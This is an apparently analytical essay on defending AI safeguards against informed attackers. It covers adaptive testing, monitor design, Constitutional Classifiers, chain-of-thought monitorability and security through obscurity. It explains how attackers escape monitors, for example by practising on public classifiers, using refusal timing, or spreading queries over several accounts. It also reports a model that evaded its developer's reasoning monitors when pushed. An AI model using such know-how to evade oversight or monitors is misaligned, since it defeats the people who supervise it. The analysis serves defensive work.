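People did best overall. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. But this compares many people with a single run of a program. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Participants didn't know that a defence might be present, so even their results probably understate what informed attackers could do.

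### A sound test

Carlini and colleagues wrote their 2019 guide for image classifiers, but most of it applies to the retailer. The tester should know everything about how the defence works, following Kerckhoffs's principle. For the retailer this means the weights and training data of both classifiers, the system prompt, and the rule for suspending accounts. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. That is too strict for a retailer that wants to predict next month's incidents, since most of its attackers may be novices. Nasr and colleagues accept that screening classifiers stop some of them. But the prediction would be out of date as soon as one expert published a tool.

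The defender may keep a secret from the tester if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by sending queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the output he expected from the one he sees. The retailer's blocking threshold also fails, because anyone can estimate it by watching which messages pass.

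Random padding met both conditions and still failed, because the attack worked whatever the secret was. So a tester also has to check whether an attacker needs to know the secret.

The test should give the attacker plenty of computation because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, almost any real attacker who can run 100 steps of gradient descent can also run 1,000. They suggest doubling the number of steps and accepting the result only if the attack gets no better. The retailer can, however, limit attempts against its live service. If its defence depends on such a limit, the test should include the limit and try to get round it, for instance with several accounts.

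An attack may fail only because it has a bug. The tester can check for this by running it on the same system without the defence, where it should succeed. If the defence is randomised, the tester can hold the randomness fixed, confirm that the attack works, and then gradually restore the randomness. If the attack fails even with the randomness fixed, the attack itself is probably faulty.

The report should give the system's performance on ordinary inputs, since a classifier that blocks everything is perfectly secure, and describe each attack with its settings. It should also count the results input by input. Let $f(a(x))$ be 1 if the model handles input $x$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 if it doesn't. The right measure over $n$ inputs is

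$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \min_{a} f(a(x)) \quad\text{and not}\quad \min_{a} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} f(a(x))$$

Suppose one attack defeats the retailer's assistant on 50 of 100 forbidden requests and another defeats it on the other 50. The formula on the right gives 50%, the assistant's score against either attack alone, while the formula on the left gives 0%, its score against an attacker who can use both.

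For language models, a person should also read the outputs scored as successful. Nasr and colleagues checked theirs by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to exploit the program that scores it. In one case, the attacker earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which is not evidence of whether the defence works.

Even a thorough test that fails to break a defence does not prove it secure. Carlini and colleagues prefer mathematical proof where it is available, but the proofs of that time covered only small changes to particular images. They also stress that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that a defence could pass every item and still be worthless.

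### What outside testers gain from inside knowledge

Outside testers can't run most of these checks if they can only send messages to the finished product. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that such access leaves auditors guessing where to look. They can't tell which part of the system refused a request, so a strong classifier can hide a weak model. A developer who knows the auditors' questions can also adjust the answers without fixing the underlying fault.

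An auditor who has the weights can calculate gradients, examine the model's internal numbers, and fine-tune the model to see whether it still has a forbidden ability. Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which includes the code, documentation, training data and results of the developer's own tests. The auditor can learn from these which shortcuts the developer took and which problems it has already looked for.

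The case for giving auditors access to gradients is stronger for image models than for language models. Most of Nasr and colleagues' success against the twelve language-model defences came from using outputs, scores and a description of the defence. An auditor of a language model may therefore gain more from a copy without safeguards and the classifiers' scores than from gradients. Fine-tuning is the main exception, since an auditor can't do it through an ordinary chat window.

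*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs, and points out that black-box tests measure the behaviour of the actual system and still work after the developer changes the architecture. Most of this is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position. An auditor who has the weights should also test the finished product, because a fault may lie in how the parts fit together.

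Developers worry that auditors will leak the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own programs on the developer's machines, so that they get the results without getting the weights. The developer would also have to check the results, since some internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Auditors could also work on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, or under confidentiality rules like those that bind financial auditors. Casper and colleagues think employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly try to hire them.

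Two government bodies have received some of this access: Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that their testers had early versions of the classifiers that guard Claude against jailbreaks, and copies of the model at every level of protection, including none. They also had descriptions of the safeguards' design, a record of known weaknesses, the detailed content rules, and the classifiers' scores in real time. The list does not include the model's weights. With the different copies, the testers could first build an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to one layer of protection after another.

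The testers found, among other things, that a false note saying a human had already reviewed a text could get that text past an early classifier, a flaw Anthropic then fixed. Another attack disguised a harmful conversation so well that the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching that one flaw. Anthropic credits some of the testers' success to their depth of access, but it gives no figures and no comparison with testers who had less access, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

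OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published the same day, describes the company's own voluntary agreements with the two bodies. NIST, which includes CAISI, says both companies made concrete security improvements because of the testing.

Because these arrangements are voluntary, a company can narrow them. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model before release and limited early use to selected US organisations. AISI may still find weaknesses when it receives the model, but some customers will already be using it by then.

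## Designing monitoring for informed attackers

The automated search that broke most of the twelve language-model defences could fail hundreds of times against one target because no monitor was counting its failures. On a live service, a monitor checks every attempt and may flag it. The retailer therefore needs to notice an attacker before he succeeds, rather than make attacks impossible. Its chance of noticing him in time depends heavily on how many attempts he needs.

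### How a short attack escapes notice

Suppose the monitor flags each hostile query with probability $p$, independently of the others. An attacker who needs $N$ queries escapes every flag with probability

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

If $p$ is 1%, an attacker who needs 1,000 queries has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of escaping, while one who needs only 20 has an 82% chance. The monitor is equally good in both cases, but the second attacker knew more. For instance, he may have known which base model to download and made his failed attempts on his own computer, where the retailer couldn't see them.

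The retailer can expect $pN$ flags, which is 10 for the long attack and 0.2 for the short one. Halving the number of queries helps an attacker about as much as halving the monitor's sensitivity. To keep the chance of escape to 5%, the monitor has to flag 0.3% of hostile queries in the long attack but 14% in the short one.

$N$ also depends on what the service returns. If $p$ is still 1%, the query counts Kaneko and Baldwin measured imply that an attacker who sees only answers almost never escapes detection. One who also sees logits needs about 100 queries and escapes 37% of the time. With visible reasoning he needs a few dozen, and at 30 queries he escapes 74% of the time. Kaneko and Baldwin suggest using their formula to turn rate limits and disclosure settings into safety margins. Measured counts are a better basis because the formula doesn't give a true minimum number of queries, though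 a more skilful attacker may need fewer queries than were measured.

Assuming that each query is flagged independently overstates how many attackers a monitor catches. Suppose half of all attackers write in a style that the monitor flags 2% of the time, and the other half write in a style it never flags. If both groups send equally many queries, the monitor flags 1% of queries on average, but half the attackers escape however many they send. An attacker who knows what the monitor misses will choose the second style.

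A monitor's miss rate can depend heavily on the style of attack. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them. Those attacks were invented records of AI agents causing harm, so the figures don't carry over to customers' messages. Still, the retailer can't state a single value of $p$ without specifying the attackers, and the value to design for is the one it measures with adaptive attacks.

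### The false-alarm side

The retailer could raise $p$ by lowering the score at which the monitor flags a message, but the monitor would then flag more honest customers. Suppose 100,000 honest customers send ten messages each in a month, and ten attackers send 1,000 each. The monitor flags 1% of hostile messages and 0.05% of honest ones. That gives 100 correct flags and 500 false ones, so five in six are false. If the attackers know enough to need only 20 messages each, the monitor produces only two correct flags and still 500 false ones, and staff who check flags by hand will probably stop paying attention.

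A second flag on the same account is much stronger evidence than the first. The table shows what happens if the retailer suspends accounts at the first flag or waits for the second.

| Account suspended at | Honest customers suspended, out of 100,000 | Chance of catching an attacker who needs 1,000 queries | Chance of catching one who needs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flag | 499 | 99.996% | 18% |
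| Second flag | 1 | 99.95% | 1.7% |

Waiting for the second flag before suspending nearly eliminates wrongful suspensions. It barely weakens the monitor against the long attack but makes it almost useless against the short one.

The figure of one wrongful suspension is also too low, because false alarms fall repeatedly on the same people. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that guard Anthropic's Claude models against requests about weapons, and reports that false alarms rose more noticeably for chemistry questions. A pharmacist who asks similar questions every day could collect several flags in a week, and the rule in the second row would suspend her.

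### Account memory and rate limits

The monitor has to store flags in order to count them. Storing them for longer makes it harder for an attacker to escape detection by waiting between attempts, but the retailer must then keep records about honest customers for just as long. If a family shares an account, one member's flags also count against the others.

Remembering flags by account works poorly against an attacker with many accounts. If he spreads 1,000 queries over 50 accounts, he will lose about one account to the second-flag rule. The retailer still gets about ten flags in total, but it will see the pattern only if it links the accounts, perhaps by payment card or by the similarity of the messages. Linking requires more data about everyone, and it can mistakenly connect strangers who share an office network.

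A rate limit gives staff time to look into early flags by slowing attacks that need many queries. At 50 messages a day, an attacker who needs 1,000 queries takes 20 days, while one who knows enough to need only 20 can finish in a morning. The limit therefore mostly restrains attackers who know little. It also hinders customers with long complaints and researchers who need thousands of answers to study the assistant. The retailer could give registered researchers a higher limit, but it would then have to decide who qualifies.

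Developers can respond to a flag with measures milder than suspension. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, including requests with both harmful and legitimate uses. Developers can justify this on weaker evidence than a suspension would need. But it also hinders people such as security researchers, whose ordinary work resembles an attack and who may not realise why the model has become less helpful.

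### What a refusal gives away

If each of the retailer's three models words its refusals differently, an attacker can tell which one stopped him. He can then skip much of the diagnosis that separates experts from novices. Using the same wording for every refusal removes most of this help, provided that the refusals also take the same time to arrive. Otherwise, he can recognize the input classifier's refusals because they arrive sooner than refusals from later checks.

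Replies that appear word by word are harder to protect. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier scores the reply at every token and stops it when the score gets too high, so the user can see roughly where the reply triggered it. The retailer could hold each reply until the check is complete, but then every customer has to wait, and Sharma and colleagues treat immediate replies as a requirement. Stopping a reply partway can also fail: in their tests, a bug in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, and one apparently successful attack depended on this bug.

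Flags don't have to be visible to the attacker. If the retailer waits a day after the decisive flag to suspend an account, the attacker can't easily tell which message caused the suspension, so he learns less about the threshold. However, the delay also gives him another day to succeed.

Uninformative refusals frustrate honest people. A customer whose harmless question was blocked doesn't know what to change, and an outside researcher can't tell whether the model or a classifier refused. The retailer could explain refusals through its support desk, where staff can ask who is calling.

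Withholding the classifiers' scores doesn't harm customers, who don't need them, but researchers lose a way to study near misses. Hiding the assistant's reasoning does more harm, because some customers would use it to check an answer and researchers use it to study how models go wrong. The retailer can hide the reasoning from customers and still give its monitor access to it.

### Constitutional Classifiers

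Sharma and colleagues' first system had the same layout as the retailer's, with one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. They trained both mainly on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is forbidden and what is allowed. The allowed subjects are included to limit false alarms.

Researchers invited 405 people to break a prototype, described its architecture to them, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The researchers also told testers which answers had passed that halfway mark, more feedback than most real attackers would get.

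However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was not commercially usable. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing power. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers, but human testers never attacked it directly. The 2025 paper therefore shows strong resistance in the prototype, but acceptable refusal rates and computing requirements only in the later version.

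Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested both properties in the same system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The older output classifier checked the reply without the question, and some replies look harmless unless one knows what the user asked. They therefore replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the question and the reply together. This worked better but used 50% more compute, so they added a lighter first stage that screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier.

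In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the guarded model's internal numbers. The model has already calculated these numbers to write its reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system refused 0.05% of traffic, or roughly one in 110 of the exchanges that reached the second stage. The first stage can flag this much traffic because a false alarm there uses some extra computation but doesn't block a customer.

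The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Queries by testers | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
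| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts of serious jailbreaks are so small. If the final system were no more robust than the oldest one, its testers would have found at most one serious jailbreak about 12% of the time. If it were only as robust as the single exchange classifier, they would have done so nearly half the time.

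Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. This overstates the improvement, because the 2025 figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations and a system with a different constitution. In their own comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of ordinary queries, and two of the newer systems refused fewer than the final one.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Its predecessor, the third in the table, also survived the paid testing programme, but outside experts later found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and a great deal of effort. An hour of testing by people of mixed expertise is therefore not equivalent to an hour of testing by specialists.

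These tests also leave out most of what account memory could add. Sharma and colleagues counted testers as active only after at least 15 queries and three blocks, so if the prototype had suspended accounts at the third block, all 183 active testers would have lost an account. Attackers who escape the monitor may also get much worse answers. Two of the methods that got past the older design reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other.

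### Monitors that attackers can't practise on

If the retailer uses a public classifier, attackers can download an exact copy and test their attacks in private, as the *Claudini* agents did with an open-weight safety classifier. If the retailer trains a classifier on private data, starting from a model that isn't public, attackers have to practise on a stand-in or on the live service, where each attempt can be flagged.

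The retailer's private classifier may well be worse than the public one, because the retailer has less data and expertise and outside researchers can't examine the classifier for flaws or bias. It can still be the better monitor if it forces attackers to send more queries. Suppose the public classifier flags 5% of hostile queries, and an attacker who has practised on a copy needs 20 of them. He escapes detection 36% of the time. A private classifier that flags only 0.5% does about as well if he has to send 200 queries, and if he has to send 1,000, he escapes less than 1% of the time. But if attacks prepared on public classifiers also work against the private one, he still needs only 20 queries and escapes 90% of the time. The retailer should test whether such attacks transfer before it gives up a stronger classifier.

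Outsiders can't easily practise against a probe if the guarded model's weights are secret, because they can't compute the internal activations the probe uses. Anthropic has this advantage with Claude. The retailer has less of it, since its assistant's activations probably still resemble those of the public base model. A company that rents a model through an API can use a probe only if the provider offers one.

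### Layers with different blind spots

A second monitor helps most when it catches what the first one misses. Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their misses are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks. Two classifiers fine-tuned from related models on the same examples are likely to resemble each other. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe and two classifiers, all trained on the same kind of data. They found that the larger classifier's scores agreed less with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's. Combining the larger classifier with the probe also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

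Sharma and colleagues used a sample of their testers' prompts to measure what each layer contributed. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training and 14% on one with it. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and an output classifier to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because testers had reworded many questions until they no longer asked for the same thing. The sample also came from attacks on a system that already had both classifiers, so it can't show how an attacker would adapt to a system with only one.

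Layered monitoring still misses some attacks. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a review of recent research, reports that in Google DeepMind's work on preventing cyberattacks, known jailbreaks succeeded more than 1% of the time against every monitoring method tested. Each layer also adds false alarms, unless it only selects exchanges for further examination, as the probe does.

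Reviewing a random sample of activity works equally well against an attacker who knows all about it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system for the company's own AI agents, which also starts with probes and continues with more expensive reviewers. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the system sends a random 5% of the activity that passes the probes for further review. Reinforcement-learning runs of the most advanced models, and internal traffic from the coding tool Codex, skip the probes and go straight to a reviewer. If 20 hostile actions all got past such a probe, there would be a 64% chance that the sample included at least one of them. The reviewer might still miss it, but the attacker can't learn in advance which actions will be drawn, and the operator can use the sample to estimate how much the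 probe misses. If the retailer did the same, a second model or the retailer's staff would read more conversations with honest customers.

### Updating after exposure

Once an attack on a monitor becomes public, anyone can repeat it in a single query, so the retailer can no longer rely on attackers failing many times first. Sharma and colleagues' method lets the developer respond more precisely than by setting a stricter threshold. The developer can add a forbidden subject to the constitution, or the new type of attack to the artificial examples, and retrain the classifiers. But retraining a monitor isn't like replacing a leaked key, because the retrained monitor may keep many of the old one's blind spots.

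An update can also make an old attack work again. OpenAI says it tests whether jailbreaks found in earlier rounds work on Astra. The retailer could do the same with the jailbreaks it has collected. If it has kept past conversations, it could also run the updated monitor over them to find accounts that used the attack before it became known. Frequent updates also cause problems for honest developers, whose harmless prompts may stop working, and for researchers, who can't repeat an experiment on a monitor that no longer exists.

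### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. A monitor that reads this reasoning may detect that a model is working towards a forbidden answer, even if the customer's message looked innocent. Developers also use such monitors to detect misbehaviour by the model itself. Such monitoring depends on the system's monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell, from the system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

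A monitored model, like a human attacker, may know about its monitor. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's technical documentation, which calls the decrease "substantial". Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. It sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers pushed it to. OpenAI notes that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

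Training can make a model's reasoning less informative. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more common when graders score it highly. If the graders see the reasoning, the model may learn to write whatever scores well, so OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that, despite this policy, graders had access to the reasoning during some training of recent OpenAI models, and that Anthropic had made the same mistake. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which found no clear sign of damage.

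OpenAI says that this kind of monitoring takes significant computing power when it checks all of Astra's outside work with tools for misaligned behaviour. The retailer's monitor would also process, and perhaps store, private details from customers' messages that the reasoning repeats. If the assistant can issue refunds, a monitor that checks each refund against the order history would still work when the reasoning reveals nothing.

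## When keeping the design secret helps

Much of the retailer's monitoring works better while attackers don't know certain details, such as the private classifier's weights or the score at which it blocks a message. Kerckhoffs accepted that some things had to stay secret, as long as an army could change them after the enemy captured them. We can judge each of the retailer's secrets the same way, by asking how hard it would be to recover from a leak.

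A replaceable secret is a small secret, such as a key, that its owner can change after exposure without redesigning the system. A design is much harder to change. Security through obscurity means relying mainly on hiding how a system works to protect it. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) compare the debates about openness in computer security and in AI. They concede that hiding a design can make an attack harder, since the attacker first has to work out what he is attacking. They object to depending on this because it gives the owner false confidence and because, in the security field's experience, systems that few people examine tend to become less robust.

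### What can serve as a key

A language model has no single key, but some safeguards around it do. For example, the retailer might want to check whether its assistant wrote a message that a customer presents as proof of a promised refund. It could use a watermark, a statistical pattern in the assistant's choice of words. In one common design, software combines a secret key with the previous token to divide the vocabulary into two halves that look random, then slightly raises the logits of one half. Anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens in a text. Ordinary text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a text with 140 almost certainly came from the assistant.

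Publishing the watermarking method doesn't reveal the key. If the key leaks, the retailer can switch to a new one the same day, but it can no longer trust the old watermark on text that might have been written after the leak. The key gives less protection against removal of the watermark, because an attacker can have another model reword the text without knowing which tokens the key favours.

A canary string is a random string that appears nowhere else, so its owner will recognise it if it turns up somewhere unexpected. The retailer could put one in its system prompt and block every reply that contains it. It could also put a different string in each contractor's copy of a document, which would show whose copy had leaked. Some canaries work because they are public. For example, a test for language models may have a published string in its files so that developers can keep the test out of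 their training data.

The retailer could also run a second check that attackers never see. The table compares these secrets with two others that the retailer might mistake for keys.

| Secret | What replacing it takes | Can queries reveal it? | Can an attack work without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark key | A new key | Partly, with many queries | Removal can; forgery is much harder |
| Canary string in the system prompt | A new string | Only if a reply containing it gets through | Yes, if the reply paraphrases the prompt |
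| Hidden second check | A new classifier or function | Hardly, if its results never reach the attacker | Sometimes, if attacks transfer |
| Blocking threshold | A new number, at the price of more false alarms or more misses | Yes | Yes, if the message scores well below it |
| Name of the base model | Another base model and another round of fine-tuning | Yes | Sometimes, with a jailbreak prepared on another model |

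### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to find known images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among the photos people upload to iCloud, its storage service. The plan combined a function on every phone with a secret one on Apple's servers, so it shows how a hidden second check might work in practice.

NeuralHash, the function on the phone, is a perceptual hash. It turns a picture into a short code that should stay the same if someone resizes or compresses the picture, whereas a cryptographic hash changes with any edit. Apple (2021) described the system in a threat model, a document that sets out which attacks a system should withstand. The full process was to work as follows:

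1. The phone computes the code of each photograph on its way to iCloud and compares it with an encrypted database of codes for known illegal images. The encryption prevents the phone from learning the result.
2. The phone sends an encrypted voucher with each photograph. Apple can't open the vouchers until an account passes a threshold, initially 30 matches.
3. Apple then opens the vouchers for the matching photographs, which contain something like a low-resolution copy of each, and checks these copies with a second perceptual hash.
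4. Apple's reviewers look at the copies that match again. If the images are illegal, they disable the account and refer it to a child safety organisation.

The threshold of 30 matches protects people well against accidental matches. Apple found three false matches among 100 million ordinary photographs, but assumed a rate of one in a million to be safe. If such errors are independent, someone would need more than five million photographs before the chance of 30 false matches reached one in a trillion. The calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who creates false matches on purpose. He could make 30 harmless pictures with forbidden codes and try to get them into the library of someone he wanted Apple to investigate.

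Apple had not published how NeuralHash worked, but every phone had a copy of it, and in its threat model Apple invited researchers to inspect the code. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) collects the press reports of what followed. On 18 August, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub published what they said was a working version of NeuralHash. Within hours, someone else announced a collision, meaning two different pictures with the same hash. Apple replied that this was not the final version of NeuralHash.

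*Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) reports that the function had been on phones since at least iOS 14.3, and that in early tests it tolerated resizing and compression but not cropping. Apple's threat model had listed cropping among the changes NeuralHash should tolerate, so outsiders had already found a possible fault.

NeuralHash, the hash function on the phone, was extracted about two weeks after the announcement, but Apple's plan did not depend on keeping it secret. 9to5Mac reported that a non-public algorithm on Apple's servers would check every account that passed the threshold, so forged pictures would have to match under that algorithm as well. Educated Guesswork's blog post *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* argues that this second hash had to be secret as well as different from NeuralHash, because an attacker who knew both could make a picture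 that matched both. Since no phone would have contained the second hash, Apple could replace it after a leak without changing anything on people's phones. Apple would have to choose another hash and ask the child safety organisations to recompute their codes, which would take much more work than changing a key.

It is less clear how well the second hash would have stopped a determined forger. Brad Dwyer, of the computer-vision company Roboflow, compared the two colliding pictures using OpenAI's CLIP model and found them easy to tell apart. But whoever made the collision was only trying to fool NeuralHash. An attacker who expected a second hash could make pictures that matched under NeuralHash and several public image models at once, and hope that they also matched under the second hash.

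The second hash also protected against forgery but not evasion. It examined only pictures that had already matched, so it could reject a false match but could not catch an illegal picture that someone had altered to escape NeuralHash. Educated Guesswork points out that the design assumed no serious attempts at evasion, since anyone could avoid the scan by turning off photo uploads. The retailer would be better off running its hidden check on messages that its other classifiers have let through.

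Hiding the second hash also disadvantaged honest users, because researchers could inspect the phone's code but not the server's. Educated Guesswork notes that Apple could have used the server's check to search for different images in different countries without leaving any sign on the phone. An auditor with confidential access to the server could have checked for this, but ordinary users would have had to trust the auditor.

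Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism of its privacy and security. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel have since reported black-box collisions in NeuralHash and in PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hash. They also note that NeuralHash remains on all devices, although Apple has not disclosed what it is for. Many widely used perceptual hashes still have unpublished designs.

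### What a defender gains by hiding a choice

Even one fact about a defence can help an attacker. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) examines whether a developer should reveal that it has defended its image classifier at all. In the experiments, an attacker prepares images on a surrogate model, either defended or undefended, and sends them to the target without any trial queries. The experiments covered nine attacks across 181 models.

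Attacks usually did more damage when the surrogate model used to prepare them matched the target in whether it was defended. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, defended classifiers mislabelled 12.28% of the images without any attack. The VNI-FGSM attack raised the error rate by 3.40 percentage points when Fenaux and colleagues prepared it on undefended surrogates, and by 17.19 points when they prepared it on a defended one. More robust surrogates did not consistently produce better attacks, so the attacker didn't need an especially robust one.

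Earlier tests of such attacks had used only undefended surrogates, which made defended classifiers look safer than they were. A developer who trusted those tests would have been assuming that attackers would not think to use a defended surrogate.

Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to work out how much secrecy helps against an attacker who does think of it. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs that the target model mislabels under the VNI-FGSM attack, which the attacker tries to raise and the defender tries to lower.

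| | Target is undefended | Target is defended |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses an undefended surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Attacker uses a defended surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the defender announces whether it will use the defended model, the attacker picks the surrogate that works better against that choice. An undefended target would then mislabel 58.16% and a defended one 36.41%, so the defender uses the defended model.

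If the defender keeps its choice secret, it can choose at random. Suppose it uses the undefended model with probability $q$. The attacker's two options then give him

$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 30.01 + 28.15q$$

with an undefended surrogate, and

$$34.84q + 36.41(1-q) = 36.41 - 1.57q$$

with a defended one. The defender does best where the two are equal, since at any other value of $q$ the attacker could gain by choosing the better surrogate. This happens at $q = 6.40/29.72$, or about 21.5%, and the error rate is then 36.07%. Secrecy therefore saves the defender 0.34 percentage points.

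Secrecy helped the defender only slightly in the other games too. Fenaux and colleagues compared secrecy with disclosure for all nine attacks on both image collections, 18 cases in total. Disclosure hurt the defender in 11 of them, by at most 1.04 points. When they also let the attacker choose the best of the nine attacks, disclosure hurt the defender by 0.18 points on ImageNet and did not hurt it on CIFAR-10.

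Part of the benefit of secrecy has little to do with attacks. Undefended ImageNet classifiers mislabelled 24.22% of ordinary photographs and defended ones 28.34%, because defensive training usually reduces accuracy. The percentages in the game include these ordinary mistakes. If we count only the errors that the attack adds, the defended model is better for the defender whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so secrecy has no benefit. Counting this way also removes the benefit in six of the other ten cases.

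Secrecy helps more against an attacker who doesn't consider that the classifier may be defended. If he prepares his images on an undefended surrogate out of habit, a defended ImageNet classifier mislabels 30.01% of them instead of 36.41%. But with a defended surrogate, he succeeds on about 35% or 36% of images whether or not the classifier is defended, so he can use one without knowing which is true. In the solution to the game, he uses a defended surrogate about 95% of the time.

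Fenaux and colleagues see their results as evidence that transparency can conflict with security. The results also fit Kerckhoffs's principle. The attacker in the game has no access to the target model, whether or not the defender discloses which kind it chose. He knows how well each kind of surrogate works against each kind of target, and how often the defender uses each kind of target. Disclosure would tell him only which kind the defender drew at random, and the defender can replace that secret by drawing again. If the defender never draws again, an attacker with query access could discover the choice from how often his images succeed. At the average rates in the table, about 40 images prepared on an undefended surrogate would usually be enough.

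Hiding a choice would help more if the defender had several equally good defences and an attack on one did little against the others. Suppose an attack prepared for the right one of two defences causes 60% errors, and an attack prepared for the wrong one causes 20%. An attacker who knows which defence is in use then causes 60% errors, while one who must guess between two equally likely defences averages 40%. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that such combinations might help, but they did not test any. The transfer results so far give little reason to expect that defences this different can be found.

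### Who finds the flaws first

Fenaux and colleagues considered only a defender and an attacker, but well-meaning researchers also look for flaws, and secrecy affects them too. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models the competition between these researchers, who report flaws, and criminals, who exploit or sell them.

Each person in the model chooses an open or a closed system to examine. A closed system costs more to examine. If $n$ people examine the same system, the chance that person $i$ is the first to find a flaw depends on their skill $s_i$:

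$$p_i = \frac{w(s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(s_j)}$$

where $w$ is a function that rises with skill. If one person has a weight of 2 and two others have 1 each, the first person has a 50% chance.

Criminals tend to value a flaw more than researchers do, because they can earn a great deal from it, while a researcher usually gets a modest payment or professional credit. Suppose examining the closed system takes extra effort worth 1 unit, and someone would have a 30% chance of being the first to find a flaw there, compared with 10% in the more crowded open system. A criminal who values a flaw at 10 would choose the closed system, where he can expect $0.3 \times 10 - 1 = 2$, over the open one, where he can expect 1. A researcher who values it at 3 would choose the open system, where she can expect 0.3, over the closed one, where she can expect −0.1. Anyone who values a flaw at less than 5 would also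 choose the open system.

Criminals therefore make up a larger share of the people who examine closed systems. Park and Park prove that someone who finds a flaw in a closed system is more likely to be a criminal than someone who finds one in an open system. If enough people are looking, a criminal is also more likely overall to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

The number of people looking for flaws matters because a closed system's flaws may go unnoticed when few people look. Suppose someone finds a flaw in the closed system only 30% of the time, and the first finder is a criminal in 60% of those cases. Criminals then find a flaw first 18% of the time. If someone always finds a flaw in the open system, and the first finder is a criminal 20% of the time, the closed system is slightly safer. But if so many people look that someone almost always finds a flaw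 in the closed system, criminals find it first nearly 60% of the time.

Park and Park calculated how many people would be enough in some examples where a fifth of them are criminals. When criminals valued flaws twice as much as researchers did on average, between 6 and 28 people were enough. When researchers valued flaws almost as much as criminals did, the number ranged from 15 to 4,303. These are cautious upper limits, and the true numbers may be much lower.

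The result depends on several assumptions:

- Criminals and researchers are equally skilled on average, but criminals tend to value flaws more.
- Examining an open system costs nothing for at least some researchers. If it costs everyone a little, the proof for very large numbers of people may fail, though Park and Park expect the result to hold for realistic numbers.
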